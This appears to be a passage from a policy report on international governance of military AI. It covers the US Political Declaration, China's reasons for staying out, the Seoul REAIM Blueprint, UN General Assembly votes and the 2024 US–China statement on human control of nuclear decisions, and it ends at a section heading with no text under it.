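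The revision therefore gained support partly by reducing what endorsing states would commit to. Such concessions are normal in diplomacy, but the declaration was voluntary from the start, so one might have expected it to need fewer of them than a treaty.

### Writing down American practice

Critics object that the declaration largely repeats what the Pentagon had already told its own staff to do. Much of the evidence for this comes from Steene and Jenks themselves, who derive the measure on bias from one of the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI and note that NATO has a very similar one. They use a 2022 Pentagon strategy to explain "appropriate care" and a Pentagon directive on the law of war to illustrate the legal measure. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes the declaration as an internationalized version of Pentagon and NATO texts.

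If that is right, the United States gave up nothing by making the declaration. Many endorsers may have given up little as well, since NATO members had already accepted similar principles. Depp, who supports the declaration, concedes that talking only to governments that already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm".

An official of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots went further, calling the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty on autonomous weapons. The timing explains some of the anger. In May 2023 the United States and six other states offered draft articles on autonomous weapons in Geneva, based on conclusions that the expert group had already accepted. In July UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for much more, a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons functioning without human control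 or oversight. Campaigners saw the declaration as a way for governments to appear active while avoiding such a treaty.

This charge is weaker than the first. The United States had opposed a treaty for years and could block one in Geneva without any declaration. Endorsing the declaration also did not stop a government from seeking a ban. Austria, which sponsors the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, endorsed the declaration and agreed to lead one of its working groups.

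American officials also answered the complaint about existing practice. Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, insisted that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper". According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), she said that it was about state practice and helping states meet the standards they had accepted. Norms often do begin when one military adopts a procedure and others copy it, until a government that lacks it has to explain why. The argument is strongest for smaller armed forces, which can adopt testing and training rules before they buy their first AI systems. A State Department official made this point to Breaking Defense in March 2024.

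A customary rule of international law requires states to follow a practice because they believe the law obliges them to. The endorsers of this text say expressly that it creates no legal obligation, so their compliance would be poor evidence of a customary rule. That compliance could still support a political norm, provided governments kept meeting and comparing what they did.

### Endorsers, one plenary and a halt

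The number of endorsers grew quickly after the November revision. In October 2023 the United States was still the only one. On November 1 Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. By November 13 the United States and 45 other states had endorsed it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The total reached 47 later that month (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*), 54 by March 2024 and 58 at the end of that year.

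More than half of the endorsers in March 2024 were European, according to Depp, and most of America's closest allies had joined. So had Libya, Malawi, Morocco, Singapore and Ukraine, which was already experimenting with AI-guided attack drones. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the states whose military AI most worried the Pentagon, had not endorsed the declaration. India and Israel had not joined either. Israel was one of the most active users of targeting software and was using AI to help select targets in Gaza.

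The endorsers held their first plenary behind closed doors at the University of Maryland on March 19 and 20, 2024. The law firm Akin Gump, in *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), counts 161 participants from 60 countries. Forty-six of these countries were endorsers and 14 were observers. The Pentagon presented its Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of online resources for applying ethical principles to real projects, and the delegates formed three working groups:

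- *Assurance*, under the United States and Bahrain, for defined uses, testing and safeguards.
- *Accountability*, under Canada and Portugal, for training, documentation and appropriate care.
- *Oversight*, under Austria, for legal reviews, senior officials' role and bias.

The State Department wanted plenaries every year, hosted by different endorsers, with smaller workshops and wargames in between. In October 2024 endorsers presented their joint work at a side event, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which was shown on UN Web TV. Published accounts of these meetings describe presentations and plans, but do not identify any weapon that an endorser redesigned or procedure that it introduced because of the declaration. A year was perhaps too short to expect such changes, and endorsers had little time after that to make them.

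Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* says that "the process stopped" after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe the declaration's capacity-building as work "previously done" and suggest that the REAIM summits take over some of it.

It is less clear whether the declaration is still American policy in 2026. Neither account reports a formal withdrawal, whereas Trump expressly rescinded Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI in June 2026 (Fudan University, 2026). *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Guterres included the declaration in a list of state-led initiatives on military AI in June 2025. But according to Just Security, the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and limits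 the military's use of AI only to "any lawful use".

The declaration is effectively dormant. The United States apparently has not renounced it and has no pressing reason to, because it is not legally binding and sets no deadlines or reporting schedule that an uninterested administration would visibly miss. Its content remains US policy to the extent that the Pentagon's own directives remain in effect. Officials must follow those directives until the department changes them, whatever happens to the declaration.

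### Why China stayed out

China endorsed the Call to Action in February 2023, and in November it joined the United States in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain. It did not endorse the US Political Declaration that month, and according to the Carnegie Council (2024) it still had not done so in September 2024. Two Chinese statements from the autumn of 2023, the Global AI Governance Initiative and a defense ministry briefing, set out China's position on military AI without mentioning the US declaration, so China's reasons for not endorsing it have to be inferred.

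Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* cites analysts who thought that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. The interest in discussions is plausible, but the reluctance to accept limits is less convincing, because the declaration limits so little. In its 2022 paper in Geneva, China had said that a person must be able to suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time, which is stricter than the declaration's measure on safeguards. The promise to release information about implementation might have bothered a military as secretive as the PLA, but each endorser could decide how much to release.

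US authorship probably mattered more. The United States based the text on its own defense policies and published it before any other government had endorsed it. By joining, China would have accepted its main rival's military doctrine as the international standard and entered a forum convened by that rival and made up mostly of its partners. Other governments were also wary of one country's dominance. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* reports that the organizers of the 2024 REAIM summit wanted discussions "not dominated by a single nation or entity". But authorship cannot be the whole explanation, because China also declined to endorse that summit's outcome, over its wording on nuclear weapons.

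Chinese officials also objected to blocs and to technology controls. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", an obvious reference to American limits on chip exports. These complaints fit the export controls much better than the declaration, which did not obstruct any country's AI development and was open to any state. But the same government issued both in the same year, and Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that Washington wanted shared rules for military AI when it was also trying to deny China the chips to build it.

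### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's program of infrastructure investment abroad (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023)). Two weeks later, Harris presented the revised American declaration in London. The Chinese initiative is mainly about civilian AI, and China later circulated it as a United Nations document.

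The full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) contains one sentence on military AI. It calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in the research, development and application of AI in the military field. The sentence covers research and development but, like China's 2021 paper in Geneva, sets no standard for judging prudence, so a government could train the world's largest military model and call the project prudent.

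On November 30 the defense ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, repeated the sentence almost word for word. He added that China opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty (Jiang 2023, *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI*). He also said that China was ready to work with others to ensure "absolute human control" over the relevant weapon systems. The ministry did not define absolute control, but taken literally it would rule out most autonomous weapons, including some that China's 2022 paper would have accepted.

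The American declaration is far better guidance for a military engineer, because an army could turn its ten measures into a checklist, which nobody could do with the Chinese sentence. The Chinese initiative is more ambitious about institutions. China supports United Nations discussions on an international institution to govern AI, and wants testing and assessment based on levels of risk. It also wants developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control and that others can review, monitor and trace it. The proposed institution could in principle administer a training limit, whereas the meetings of the declaration's endorsers had no such purpose. However, the initiative does not give it authority over armed forces or describe any way to inspect them.

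The initiative also demands that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. This principle is compatible with a training limit that applies equally to all countries. It would conflict with a limit that let the United States keep larger models than China could train, and with letting American officials decide how much computing power China may have.

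## 2024: the Seoul summit and the first General Assembly votes

The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action, a more detailed text than the one from the first summit in The Hague. The United States endorsed the Blueprint, but China, which had endorsed the Hague text, did not. Between December 2023 and December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI. The Assembly requested reports and consultations in these resolutions but imposed no restrictions. It asked more of governments in its resolutions on AI in general, but those do not cover military AI.

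### What the Blueprint added

South Korea hosted the summit on September 9 and 10 with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, according to Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that 61 states supported the Blueprint. The supporters included the United States, Japan, France, Pakistan and Ukraine. Another 30 countries attended but did not endorse it, according to Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*.

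The Blueprint, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), has 20 points and is more specific than the Hague text about what should concern governments. It calls for particular attention to AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and AI in cyber, electronic and information operations. The risks it lists include an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. It also calls for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the Hague text had not mentioned.

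Some of the guidance would be demanding if armed forces took it literally. Relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what a system produces. An officer can trace a radar alert to a sensor reading, but even the developers of a large language model cannot fully explain how it arrived at a recommendation. The word "adequately" lets each military decide how much understanding is enough.

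The Blueprint mentions arms control only as something AI could help with, for example by improving compliance monitoring. It does not suggest that an arms control agreement might one day limit AI.

The Blueprint also requires little of its endorsers. Most of its points begin with verbs such as "affirm", "recognize", "stress" and "note". Three begin with "commit", but they cover only further discussions, cooperation on capacity-building and continued dialogue. The strongest word in the text, "must", appears only where the Blueprint repeats that military AI has to comply with the law. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) pointed out that the Blueprint sets no penalties for violations.

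Point 12 of the Blueprint matters most for a training limit. It stresses that efforts on responsible military AI "do not hamper the efforts on research, development, experimentation and innovation". This could just be a reassurance that testing and legal reviews need not slow engineers down. But a government could also cite it as a condition that any later rule must meet. A training limit could not meet that condition, because its purpose is to stop some development. The guiding principles agreed in Geneva had protected only peaceful uses of autonomous technology, while the Blueprint, a document about armed forces, extends a similar assurance to AI research in general.

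Analysts disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. RSIS (2025) considered the Blueprint an improvement on the Call to Action, while the Carnegie Council described its principles as the lowest common denominator. Both assessments are fair, since the list of dangerous applications is a real advance that gives later negotiators a place to start, but the obligations are about as light as they were in The Hague.

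### China's silence about its reasons

China sent a delegation to Seoul, which took part in the ministerial discussion. On September 11 a Chinese television reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, for details of the summit. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), she listed the principles the delegation had presented: a prudent and responsible attitude, developing AI for good, a people-centered approach, agile governance and multilateralism. She said other parties had recognized them well. She did not mention the Blueprint, and Fox News observed that she gave no reason for China's decision.

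The head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun of the foreign ministry's arms control department, was slightly more concrete. He asked major powers in particular to respect other countries' security concerns, avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). He also recommended risk assessments, staff training and "graded and specialized management", which presumably means stricter handling of riskier systems. The newspaper accused foreign media of hyping China's refusal but did not explain why China refused.

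Almost everything Mao and Ma said is compatible with the Blueprint, which also warns of arms races and miscalculation, says AI should be human-centric, and calls for training programs and a flexible approach to governance. China's reasons for not endorsing it must therefore lie in something its officials did not mention. The most likely is the sentence on nuclear weapons, although China accepted a narrower one with the United States two months later.

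Two other passages in the Blueprint may have contributed to China's decision not to endorse it. One lists the US Political Declaration among the initiatives that should complement one another, which gave some standing to a text that China had declined to join. Another stresses the need to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, which Washington could have quoted in defense of its limits on chip exports. The Blueprint adds that such controls should not undermine equitable access to AI outside the military, but this only partly addresses China's complaints about technology controls. Neither official indicated that China found the Blueprint too restrictive, which would have been hard to argue.

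### Three resolutions

At the summit, Kenya's defense minister announced that her country, the Netherlands and South Korea would lead the first UN resolution on responsible military AI. The Assembly had already addressed autonomous weapons. Drafts on such subjects go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, and then to the full Assembly. A majority is enough to pass them at both stages, so no government has the veto it has in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots valued the Assembly for this reason and called for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none".

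In 2023, Austria submitted the first draft UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, with 42 co-sponsors. In the resulting resolution, 78/241, the Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the concerns these weapons raise, in particular through the expert group in Geneva. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on how to address these concerns and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report within a year. It also asked him to invite views from organizations such as the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and companies.

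A year later, in resolution 79/62, the UN General Assembly noted his report "with appreciation" and arranged two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025. Stop Killer Robots called this a modest approach and thought the sponsors had been careful to support the Geneva group's mandate.

South Korea and the Netherlands led Resolution 79/239, which concerns other military uses of AI. The Assembly affirmed that existing international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asked for another report on governments' views, focused on areas other than autonomous weapons.

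| Resolution | Main request | For–against–abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, autonomous weapons (December 2023) | Report on governments' views | 152–4–11 | In favor | Abstained |
| 79/62, autonomous weapons (December 2024) | Two days of informal consultations | 166–3–15 | In favor | Totals only |
| 79/239, military AI (December 2024) | Report on governments' views | 159–2–5 | In favor | Totals only |

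The 2023 totals come from the UN General Assembly's voting record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2024) lists all eleven states that abstained, including China, Iran, Israel and North Korea, and the four that voted against: Belarus, India, Mali and Russia. The 2024 totals come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), which does not break them down by country, so the table gives no Chinese vote for that year. The United States voted for the military AI resolution but opposed a similar text in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

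According to Reaching Critical Will, when governments explained their 2024 First Committee votes on autonomous weapons, the United States spoke for a group of states and China spoke only for itself. Neither explained its vote on military AI. Russia and Israel asked for votes on parts of the autonomous weapons text, and the Assembly voted separately on 19 of its paragraphs. Five consecutive operative paragraphs drew between 19 and 21 abstentions each, more than the resolution as a whole.

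Russia made the main objection in 2023, when it told the First Committee that the draft would only divide the discussion, according to the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly. It preferred the Geneva group and the faithful implementation of existing obligations. The objection has some merit, because a second forum can give governments an excuse to delay in the first. But Russia could block any result in Geneva, which gives reason to doubt its stated case for that forum. Egypt voted for the draft and argued that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

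The 2023 votes are a poor guide to what Washington and Beijing would accept. The United States voted for the resolution despite having rejected a binding treaty on autonomous weapons for years, while China abstained despite having called for a binding ban, although a very narrow one. The United States could vote for a report and still oppose a treaty. China's abstention is harder to explain, because the resolution left the definition of an autonomous weapon open and kept the Geneva group as the main forum. Perhaps Beijing disliked opening a second forum in which it had no veto, but Washington had no veto there either.

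### What an Assembly majority can do

None of the three resolutions forbids a weapon, a use of AI or a training run. Resolution 79/239 comes closest to covering training, because it affirms that existing law applies to the life cycle of a military system, which includes its development. But existing law does not limit the size of a model.

Reports and consultations can still lead to further action. They require governments to put their views in writing, and campaigners can learn from them how large a majority supports their position. The Assembly can also do more than it did in 2024. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a vote, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. It later convened the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

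The nuclear treaty shows the weakness of this route, because no state that possesses nuclear weapons has joined it. In 2024 the Assembly adopted its yearly resolution supporting the treaty by 127 votes to 44, according to Reaching Critical Will, but the vote did not eliminate any warheads. A majority could start negotiations on autonomous weapons over the objections of Washington, Beijing or Moscow, but could not make any of them sign the result. The problem would be worse for a training limit, because so few countries have the chips for the largest runs. A treaty without the United States and China would cover almost none of the training it was meant to stop, even if a hundred other states joined.

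### General AI resolutions and the military exclusion

In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in general, 78/265, which the United States had drafted. Morning Star reports that 123 countries co-sponsored it, including China. On July 1 the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, 78/311, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the United States supported it. The two governments backed each other's resolutions at a time when they could not agree on the Blueprint. Both resolutions leave out military AI, as do two later UN decisions.

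| Text | Scope | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265, safe and trustworthy AI (March 2024) | AI systems "in the non-military domain" | Adopted without a vote | Led the drafting | Co-sponsored |
| 78/311, capacity-building (July 2024) | Non-military domain | Adopted without a vote | Supported | Led the drafting |
| Scientific panel (February 2026) | Non-military domain, under its terms of reference | 117–2–2 | Against | In favor |
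| Second Committee draft (November 2026) | Non-military uses of AI in development | 79–57, with 42 or 47 abstentions | Objected | Not reported |

The exclusion of military AI matters most in the American text, resolution 78/265. In it, the Assembly called on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The call is not binding, but it is worded as a limit on use, and it is stronger than anything in the three resolutions on weapons and military AI. If the resolution had covered armed forces, the call would have given critics a standard for judging the software that proposes targets for air strikes.

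The scientific panel's 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese, serve three-year terms. Guterres has said the panel's task is to bridge the knowledge gap in AI and assess AI's economic and social effects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel.

Russia sponsored the November 2026 draft in the Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. The draft supports the panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). It also contains a clause on respecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the draft excludes military applications. It reports 42 abstentions in the committee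 vote, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47. Neither outlet reports China's vote. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

The United States complained that this draft favored particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had properly begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. None of these disputes concerned armed forces. By late 2026, the exclusion of military AI was one of the few parts of a general AI resolution that governments did not dispute.

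### Why the exclusion suited both governments

The 2024 resolutions on AI and development left out military AI partly because of ordinary UN practice. The First Committee handles military questions, and diplomats who want a development text to pass without a vote have good reason to keep weapons out of it. If the resolutions had covered military AI, Russia and others could have demanded votes on individual paragraphs, as Russia did with both of that year's First Committee texts.

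The exclusion also served particular interests, although neither government has described it this way. It let the United States win worldwide support for principles on safe AI without applying them to the Pentagon. American rules for military AI remained in texts that Washington had written itself. A majority that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons would have controlled any UN text on the subject.

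China supports a large UN role in governing AI, and the exclusion of military AI let it do so without inviting scrutiny of the PLA. The exclusion also helped China's argument about access to technology. In resolution 78/311, the Assembly called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which fits Beijing's long-standing complaint about American export controls. Washington justifies those controls mainly by the military uses of advanced chips. The United States could not have supported a resolution that promised the same openness for military AI, but one limited to civilian AI did not commit it to anything on chips it considered a military risk.

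The Trump administration's vote in February 2026 shows that leaving out defense programs does not guarantee American consent. The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the scientific panel "a significant overreach" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She also refused to cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She objected to UN involvement in AI governance itself, even through a panel that can only publish assessments and has no access to military programs. A body that could inspect those programs would face the same objection, along with several others.

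Civilian and military AI are also much easier to separate in use than in training, because a developer may not know during training whether an army will buy a general-purpose model. None of the four general texts settles how to classify such a model. If governments copied the exclusion into a training limit, a developer could cite a defense contract to argue that a training run belonged to the military domain. The largest run in the country could then escape the limit, even if most of the model's users were civilians.

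## November 2024: the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, and its test at the UN

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first understanding between the United States and China on a military use of AI. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a broader text, resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command systems. The United States voted against it and China abstained.

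### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of systems a government uses to detect attacks and direct its nuclear forces. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists its main functions as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and the execution of commands. In a crisis, a satellite might detect the heat of what looks like a missile launch. Analysts would judge whether the launch was real, planners would set out options, the national leader would choose one, and secure links would carry the order to the crews.

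Militaries could use AI at any of these steps. A warning model could distinguish missile launches from fires and reflections. An analysis model could combine the warning with other intelligence and estimate what the rival intended. A planning model could match weapons to targets and rank the options. At the last step, software could order the launch with no person involved.

Militaries are mostly interested in the earlier steps. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison of American and Chinese sources by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. The American sources emphasize warning, attack assessment, decision support and targeting, while the Chinese sources emphasize strategic early warning, command decisions, targeting and missile guidance. The comparison covers what people in each country write about, and governments keep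 their installed systems secret.

Mennesson and Harjani worry that because developers have few real cases to train a system on, it may perform well in simulations but fail in a real crisis. An adversary could also corrupt the training data, for example to make a warning system ignore a particular threat, and people might not notice until a crisis.

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a model examines 1,000 suspicious heat signatures a year and mistakes one harmless signature in 10,000 for an attack. It will raise a false alarm about once every ten years. If a real attack comes once in a thousand years and the model always detects it, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. A leader who receives an alarm still has full authority over whether to launch, but may have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. Mennesson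 and Harjani warn that people under pressure may rely too heavily on a model because its recommendations look more objective than a colleague's.

The example also shows why militaries want better AI. If the error rate fell to one in 100,000, there would be one false alarm a century. ORF notes that more accurate processing could reduce false alarms and help prevent accidental launches.

### How the sentence on human control became shorter

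In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to keep human control over nuclear decisions. Under the promise, people stay involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing" a government's decision on the use of nuclear weapons. France repeated the promise for all three at the United Nations in October 2025, in its *Explanation of vote* (2025).

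The word "informing" extends this promise to the warning and analysis that come before a decision, and "executing" extends it to the transmission of the order afterward. Other words weaken the promise, because each government decides which actions are "critical" and an officer who merely watches a screen might count as "involved".

The United States put the same commitment into the first version of its Political Declaration in February 2023, but dropped it in the November revision. The Seoul Blueprint restored it in September 2024, adding that the commitment did not prejudice the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. China endorsed neither the Declaration nor the Blueprint.

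American officials were also approaching China directly. Biden and Xi had agreed in California in November 2023 to begin government talks on AI. In early May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western promise. American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on May 14. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement, and the governments held no second round while Biden was in office.

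Little is public about how the two governments got from the Geneva talks to the agreement in Lima. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, so relations on nuclear questions were getting worse. The sentence the leaders accepted in November was narrower than the one American officials had been promoting. Chinese negotiators may have refused the words about informing and executing, or the Americans may have offered a shorter text because they thought it was all they could get.

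According to the White House readout, which Lonergan quotes, the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout recorded the same commitment. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 attributed the affirmation to both countries, so its wording was not in dispute.

Both readouts also called for the prudent and responsible development of military AI. China had used that phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative a year earlier, while the language on human control came from the Western promise, so each government could recognize some of its own wording. But the Chinese readout also set out Xi's "red lines", including Taiwan, and the White House did not adopt them as common ground.

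### What the Lima statement covers

Read literally, the statement rules out a machine that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons. It still allows both militaries to use AI to warn of an attack, assess it and recommend targets. A planning model could even give the leader a single option and a countdown, because a person would still make the decision. Once the leader had decided, AI could also help transmit the order or guide the missile.

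The statement does not define human control, which matters for systems that act on old orders. Suppose a leader orders in peacetime that missiles launch automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions in the capital and all contact with the government is lost. A person would have made the decision to launch, perhaps years earlier, but software would determine whether the conditions were met. A government could argue that this keeps the decision under human control, and its rival could reasonably disagree.

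The statement also places no limit on development. Either military could train a model of any size, on any data, and connect it to its nuclear command system, as long as a person made the final decision. It could also build and test an automatic launch system, provided it did not put the system into use.

Unlike most rules on AI, the agreement applies directly to armed forces, because they hold the nuclear weapons. But it has no legal force, and neither government can check the other's compliance. An inspector would need access to some of the most secret software in the world, and a later update could invalidate the inspection's findings.

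These gaps help to explain why both governments could accept the agreement, which required neither to cancel a program or admit inspectors. The United States had already promised more in 2022. China has a policy of no first use of nuclear weapons, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs restated in a report on China's implementation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that intends only to retaliate has less reason to let a machine make the decision in order to save a few minutes. This argument would weaken if China planned to launch as soon as it detected incoming missiles, and its interest in early warning would be consistent with such a plan. Even then, leaders have a strong personal reason to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves.

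### How much the statement is worth

Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published an assessment in November 2026 that gives reasons for both disappointment and hope. The institute says governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons but have still made no formal commitments to renounce one. It also says military AI has its effects mainly through how organizations change their training, doctrine and routines around a new tool.

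A command staff, for example, might start reading a model's summaries because they save time. After a few years, fewer officers would know how to interpret the raw sensor data, and those who did would be out of practice. Humans would still make the launch decision, but without being able to properly check the information behind it. The Lima statement does not address this problem, which is much more likely than a government deliberately handing control of its arsenal to a machine.

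Perry World House nevertheless suggests that agreements may be easier to reach where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. The institute argues that an agreement could remain relevant for years because its relevance depends on how fast militaries can absorb AI, which is slower than the pace of technical change that critics often call too fast for diplomacy. It adds that many of the relevant standards and testing practices come from private companies and are partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without revealing classified programs.

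That reply is stronger for nuclear command than for AI in general. Armed forces have good reason to be slow to change systems whose failure could start a nuclear war. But a company can train a new model in months, so a treaty on training could not count on the same delay.

Even a brief joint statement on nuclear weapons has some value when other nuclear diplomacy is failing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May 2026 the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement on a final document.

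Both governments have also continued to endorse human control since President Biden, who made the agreement, left office. The Trump administration joined the restatement of the broader Western promise in October 2025, and the Chinese readout of the Trump-Xi meeting of September 2026 affirmed that AI must stay under human control. Governments have little reason to drop a promise that doesn't require them to change what they do, so this continuity is weaker evidence than it seems. The Lima agreement shows that Washington and Beijing can agree on wording about military AI when both already do what it requires, but we can infer very little from it about whether they would accept a limit on something they want to do.

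### What the Assembly asked for in resolution 80/23

Mexico began consultations on a draft resolution in July 2025 and presented it to the First Committee on October 30. The Arms Control Association describes the text as the General Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command systems. Mexico's delegate stressed that the resolution would have no budgetary implications and that Mexico was not proposing any new mechanism or process, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

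In the resolution, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that integrate AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The resolution is not legally binding, although "demanded" is a strong verb for the Assembly.

The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish national policies affirming the principle. According to ORF, these policies should make clear that the systems will not be capable of initiating a decision to use nuclear weapons autonomously. This goes further than the Lima agreement, because a rule about what a system is capable of affects its design. A military that followed it could not install an automatic launch mode and promise to leave it off. The rule would not limit the model's size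 or training.

The remaining requests concern discussion. The Assembly called for a common understanding and for confidence-building measures within existing disarmament forums, and put the subject on its 2026 agenda.

| Text | What people must control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western promise (2022) | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Made the promise | Not a party |
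| Political Declaration, first version (February 2023) | The same | Drafted it | Did not endorse |
| Political Declaration, revised (November 2023) | No provision on nuclear weapons | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Seoul Blueprint (September 2024) | The same as in 2022 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima statement (November 2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| Resolution 80/23 (December 2025) | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Against | Abstained |

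China has accepted only the narrowest of these formulas. The United States has accepted broader ones, but it voted against a resolution whose preamble takes note of the US-China statement and urges other governments to make similar declarations.

### The vote

The First Committee approved the draft on October 31, 2025, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that the United States voted against the text as a whole and against both paragraphs that the committee voted on separately. China abstained in all three votes. On December 1 the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and neither government changed its position.

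None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. According to Reaching Critical Will, the United States, Britain, France and Russia requested votes on the text or parts of it. China did not, which fits its abstention.

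Many American allies also abstained, including Japan, South Korea, Canada and most of NATO's European members, though Australia voted in favor. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) treats the opposition and abstentions of nuclear-armed states and their allies as a sign of grave danger. But some countries that abstained had narrower concerns. Japan told the committee that it recognized the subject's importance but wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI.

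The most contested passage was a paragraph in the preamble about technical weaknesses. It warns that malfunctions, intrusions and biases could lead AI to produce misleading outputs, which could result in the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The committee kept it by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions. Switzerland abstained because the paragraph seemed to confuse general digital risks with those specific to AI, and might overstate the danger of an AI error directly causing a nuclear incident. Pakistan voted for the paragraph but abstained on the text as a whole.

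### The reasons governments gave

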